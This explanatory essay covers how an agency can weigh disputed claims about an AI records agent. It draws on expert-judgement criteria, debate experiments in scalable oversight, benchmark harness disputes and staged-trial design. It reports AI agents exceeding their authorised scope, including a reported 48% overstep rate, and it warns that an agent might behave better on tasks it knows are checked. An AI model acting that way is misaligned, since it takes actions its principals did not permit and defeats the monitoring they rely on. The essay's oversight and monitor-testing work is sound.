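**Arguments.** A layperson can't check most of an expert's technical statements, but she can watch the exchange. If one expert rebuts every point and the other never replies, Goldman thinks this is some indication that the first knows more. In a dispute over AI, a challenger may have no reply to "our internal logs show otherwise" because she hasn't seen the logs, so her silence is weak evidence about her expertise. The developer does have the logs, so its failure to answer a specific objection is a real reason for doubt. Goldman also warns against being impressed by quick, smooth answers, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses can give those without knowing more.

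**Agreement.** Goldman shows that a second expert's agreement can be worthless, however reliable she is. Suppose expert X endorses a claim and expert Y then agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds that the claim is true by:

P(Y agrees, if X endorses the claim and it is true) ÷ P(Y agrees, if X endorses the claim and it is false)

If Y would follow X equally often whether the claim is true or false, the ratio is 1 and Y's agreement doesn't change the odds. Suppose the records agency is 80% sure of the developer's claim, or 4 to 1. If a consultant who endorses 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones endorses this one, the odds rise to 12 to 1, or about 92%. A second consultant's endorsement would raise them to 36 to 1 if she ran equally good tests of her own, but would leave them at 12 to 1 if she only read the first consultant's report and trusted it. A judge should therefore ask what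 each expert examined before counting how many agree. Goldman allows that Y can add something without new data if she looks for flaws that X never considered.

**Credentials.** A degree or professional accreditation shows that someone is competent, but even a skilled security engineer who has read only the developer's published report doesn't know what the developer left out.

**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of studies sponsored by non-profits and only 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference. An AI developer has a financial interest in being believed, whether or not its claim is true. That interest makes its word weaker evidence but doesn't show that the claim is false. Challengers can have interests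 too, especially if they work for a rival.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence, because claims that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. The records agency could ask the developer's earlier customers what the developer promised them and what happened. This works even if the challenger never gets access, though the customers can report only the unauthorised actions they noticed.

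### Experiments with judges who cannot see the text

Several research groups have tested whether a judge can find the truth by listening to two better-informed opponents debate. They wanted to know whether people could use such debates to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) tested debate using hard questions about science-fiction stories. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge couldn't read the story and saw only their arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, whom the researchers had told to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Most of the 19 participants were students from New York University's debate team. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads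 to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which AI models did all the debating.

| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | Correct after a debate | Correct after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | 84% | 74% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | AI models | People | 88% | 78% |
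| Khan and colleagues | AI models | AI models | 76% | 54% |

Debate helped in every case except the one with GPT-4, which was poor at both debating and lying. A single adviser can hide evidence with no opponent to point it out. When judges consulted one human adviser, 52% of their wrong judgements involved failing to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. An agency that hears only from the developer faces much the same problem. Khan and colleagues also found that AI judges became more accurate when debaters were made more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was. If this carries over to purchasing, an official who meets only the developer's sales team will judge less accurately when that team is more persuasive.

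In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended these experiments by using AI models as judges and adding tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and image interpretation. Debate worked better than a single adviser on every type of task when the adviser was randomly assigned a side to argue. But compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate clearly helped only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Results on the other tasks were mixed.

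All these experiments used models far behind today's best, and questions about short stories rarely involve judges' existing beliefs. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19, on which many of them had firm views. Among judges with mainstream beliefs, 8.6% of judgements went from right to wrong after a debate, compared with 22.9% after consulting a single adviser. The single adviser also made these judges more confident even when they stayed wrong. So debate seems to keep its advantage even when judges already have firm views.

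These results support hearing both sides, but they have a serious limitation when applied to disputes about AI. In the story experiments, both debaters had read the story. A challenger without access to the evidence is like a debater arguing about a story that only her opponent has read, and hearing from both sides may then be little better than consulting a single adviser. The experiments therefore support giving someone on the challenger's side access to the evidence more strongly than they support holding a debate without it.

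Debate alone would also not satisfy the records agency, which needs to be 90% sure. If it started at even odds and its judge was right 84% or 88% of the time about true and false claims alike, a verdict for the developer would leave it only 84% or 88% sure. It could do better by ignoring hesitant verdicts. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgements made with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. But judges can be overconfident. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure. Some of their mistakes were easy to avoid, since in a quarter of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

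### Long and obscure arguments

The debaters in the story experiments could prove that their quotations were genuine. Khan and colleagues point out that without such proof, a dishonest debater could invent another story in which the wrong answer was right. An AI developer can prove that an extract from its logs is genuine, but that doesn't show the extract is typical.

A party can also mislead the judge without inventing anything, by making an argument too long to check. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, described this in 2020 as the problem of "obfuscated arguments". Suppose one step in a developer's 200-step argument is wrong. The challenger has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but she doesn't know which step fails. If the judge has time to check ten steps at random, he has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. Otherwise, all ten look fine, as they would in a sound argument.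 Dividing the argument into parts helps only if somebody can tell which part contains the mistake. The developer may not be acting dishonestly, since its own engineers may not know about the mistake.

Michael and colleagues hope that a judge facing such an argument would at least report being unsure. That is the right response if the developer has the burden of proof, because the claim then counts as unproven. The developer can then offer a shorter argument or a test whose result the judge can understand. The same rule should apply to a challenger who submits a 200-step proof that the system is dangerous.

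### ARC Prize's two scores for one model

A test can settle a dispute when the judge can't follow the arguments, as long as both sides know in advance what the test will measure. Two scores for GPT-6 Astra show what can go wrong when they don't.

The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. A model plays through a *harness*, the software that controls, among other things, what the model remembers between moves. The official harness was deliberately basic and the same for every model. One reason, according to The Decoder, is that a score achieved with a special harness can reflect its builders' cleverness instead of the model's. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game its builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

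OpenAI objected to the basic harness in July because it discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves when the record grew too long (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). When OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with two settings from its own products, which kept the reasoning and summarised long records, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

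When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports these best scores:

| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| What the model keeps between moves | Notes it chooses to write | Its private reasoning, with long records compressed |
| What the score measures | How models compare under the same minimal conditions | How well a model plays with its developer's own memory features |
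| GPT-6 Astra's best score | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Cost of that run | 26,098 dollars | 18,817 dollars |

Both scores are correct, but many people compared the wrong ones. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how the 99.9% spread alongside GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW had earlier compared the two itself. The fair comparison is between 62.7% and 7.8%, and that is still a very large improvement. ARC Prize also said it wasn't claiming the model was AGI (artificial general intelligence), because the games are much simpler and more predictable than the real world.

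The agreed procedure kept this dispute small. ARC Prize used games that weren't public, ran the model itself and published both scores on the day of the launch, along with the harness used for each. Anyone could see why the scores differed, so the only question left was which one suited a given purpose. A buyer comparing several companies' models would want the Standard score, while one planning to use OpenAI's memory features would learn more from the other.

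Readers had a harder time checking figures that OpenAI controlled. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post and found changes to five measurements. The model's reported hallucination rate, for example, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Some changes favoured a competitor, and one specialist told Fortune that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch. Even so, a reader who saw only one copy couldn't have known that the figures differed between copies.

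Neutral testers need checking too. ARC Prize takes donations from AI companies. It discloses them, gives donors no say over results and has an outside academic panel review its methods. However, its policy caps each run at $10,000, and both runs in the table cost more.

A test of puzzle-solving is irrelevant to the records agency. OpenAI has a more relevant test, which measures how often a model goes beyond its authorised scope when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test and reported the results itself. Before anyone tests the records agent, the developer and the challenger should agree in writing on the tasks, the harness, the permissions, what counts as an unauthorised action, and who will run the test and publish the result. The harness should be the one the agency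 will use.

### What to do while the dispute is open

A neutral test takes time to arrange, and the agency has to do something in the meantime. It has options besides refusing the agent altogether or relying on it fully.

**Narrower reliance** limits what the system can do. In September 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI had classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity and would let only a small group of testers use the model's full cyber capabilities. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Customers could therefore use the model for other work while people still disagreed about its most dangerous abilities. The restriction protects outsiders only if it holds, so somebody has to keep testing it.

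**Staged release** limits how many people use the system at first. OpenAI began by giving GPT-6 Astra to some organisations and planned to extend it to paying customers and outside software developers over the following days. A few days may be enough to find common faults, but they reveal little about rare ones. At the records developer's claimed rate, an agency with 10,000 tasks a month would average one unauthorised action a month. A stage should last long enough for the failures people worry about to show up.

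A pause makes sense when even limited use could do serious harm, or when nobody can tell whether a restriction works. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement-learning training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. It said it wanted more evidence of alignment, but outsiders couldn't tell how much would be enough.

Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes a remedy for decisions like this. Every important choice should come with the condition under which it would have gone the other way, in a form that a third party can test. Lumbroso distinguishes reasons that are *legible*, *contestable* and *verifiable*. Suppose the records developer pauses its agent because of doubts about the monitor:

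- "We need more confidence in the monitor" is legible, because others can read the reason.
- "We will resume when the monitor catches all 300 planted actions" is contestable, because it states what would change the decision.
- If an outsider can plant the actions and count how many the monitor catches, the reason is also verifiable.

Lumbroso's examples are mostly projects he ran himself, and he presents them as illustrations, so they don't show that such records lead to better decisions. The records do at least let people notice when somebody has ignored a condition. A pause also needs a review date. Without one, it can turn into a ban that nobody decided on, or end quietly when the developer needs the revenue.

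### An interim order for the records agency

Suppose the challenger has produced the leaked log with 8 unauthorised actions in 20,000 tasks. The developer replies that the log comes from an unusual customer, but it hasn't yet disclosed its totals. The agency is now 80% sure of the claim. That is too low for the full job but high enough to let the agent index deeds without altering them, which would gain the agency 20,000 dollars on average. It could issue this order:

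| When | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The agent starts indexing deeds. For all other tasks it can only propose changes, and a clerk approves or rejects each one | If the agent alters a live file without approval, the agency suspends it the same day |
| Day 14 | The developer discloses its total tasks and unauthorised actions for all customers over the past year | If it refuses, the agency treats the leaked log as typical and suspends the agent |
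| Day 30 | The challenger plants 300 unauthorised actions in a test copy, and an outside engineer counts how many the monitor catches | If the monitor misses any, the agent can't take on the full job until a repaired monitor passes a new test |
| Day 90 | The agency counts the unauthorised actions that the agent took or proposed in about 30,000 tasks | None: the agent gets the full job. From 1 to 8: it keeps only the indexing. At least 9: the agency stops using it |

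The day 90 limits come from the developer's own claim. An agent that averaged exactly 1 unauthorised action per 10,000 tasks would take 9 or more in 30,000 tasks about one time in 260. A clean trial would raise the agency's confidence in the claim from 80% to about 95%, if the true rate is 1 in 20,000 when the claim is true and just over 1 in 10,000 when it is false.

An agent that meets the claim could still fall short of a clean trial, but it would probably keep the indexing work. If the developer wants a longer trial, it should ask for one before day 1. At one minute per task, approving 10,000 tasks a month during the trial will take about 167 hours of staff time, or roughly one full-time clerk.

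If the agent gets the full job, clerks should keep checking 1,000 randomly chosen tasks a month. The agent should have no way to tell which tasks they are checking, in case it behaves better on those. It would go back to the trial if it got a new model version or wider permissions. The order should lapse after day 90 unless the agency renews it in writing, so that a temporary permission doesn't become permanent because people forgot about it.

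The agency should also write down what would have changed its decision. It would have given the agent the full job at once if it had been more than 90% sure of the claim, and refused even the indexing if it had been less than two-thirds sure.
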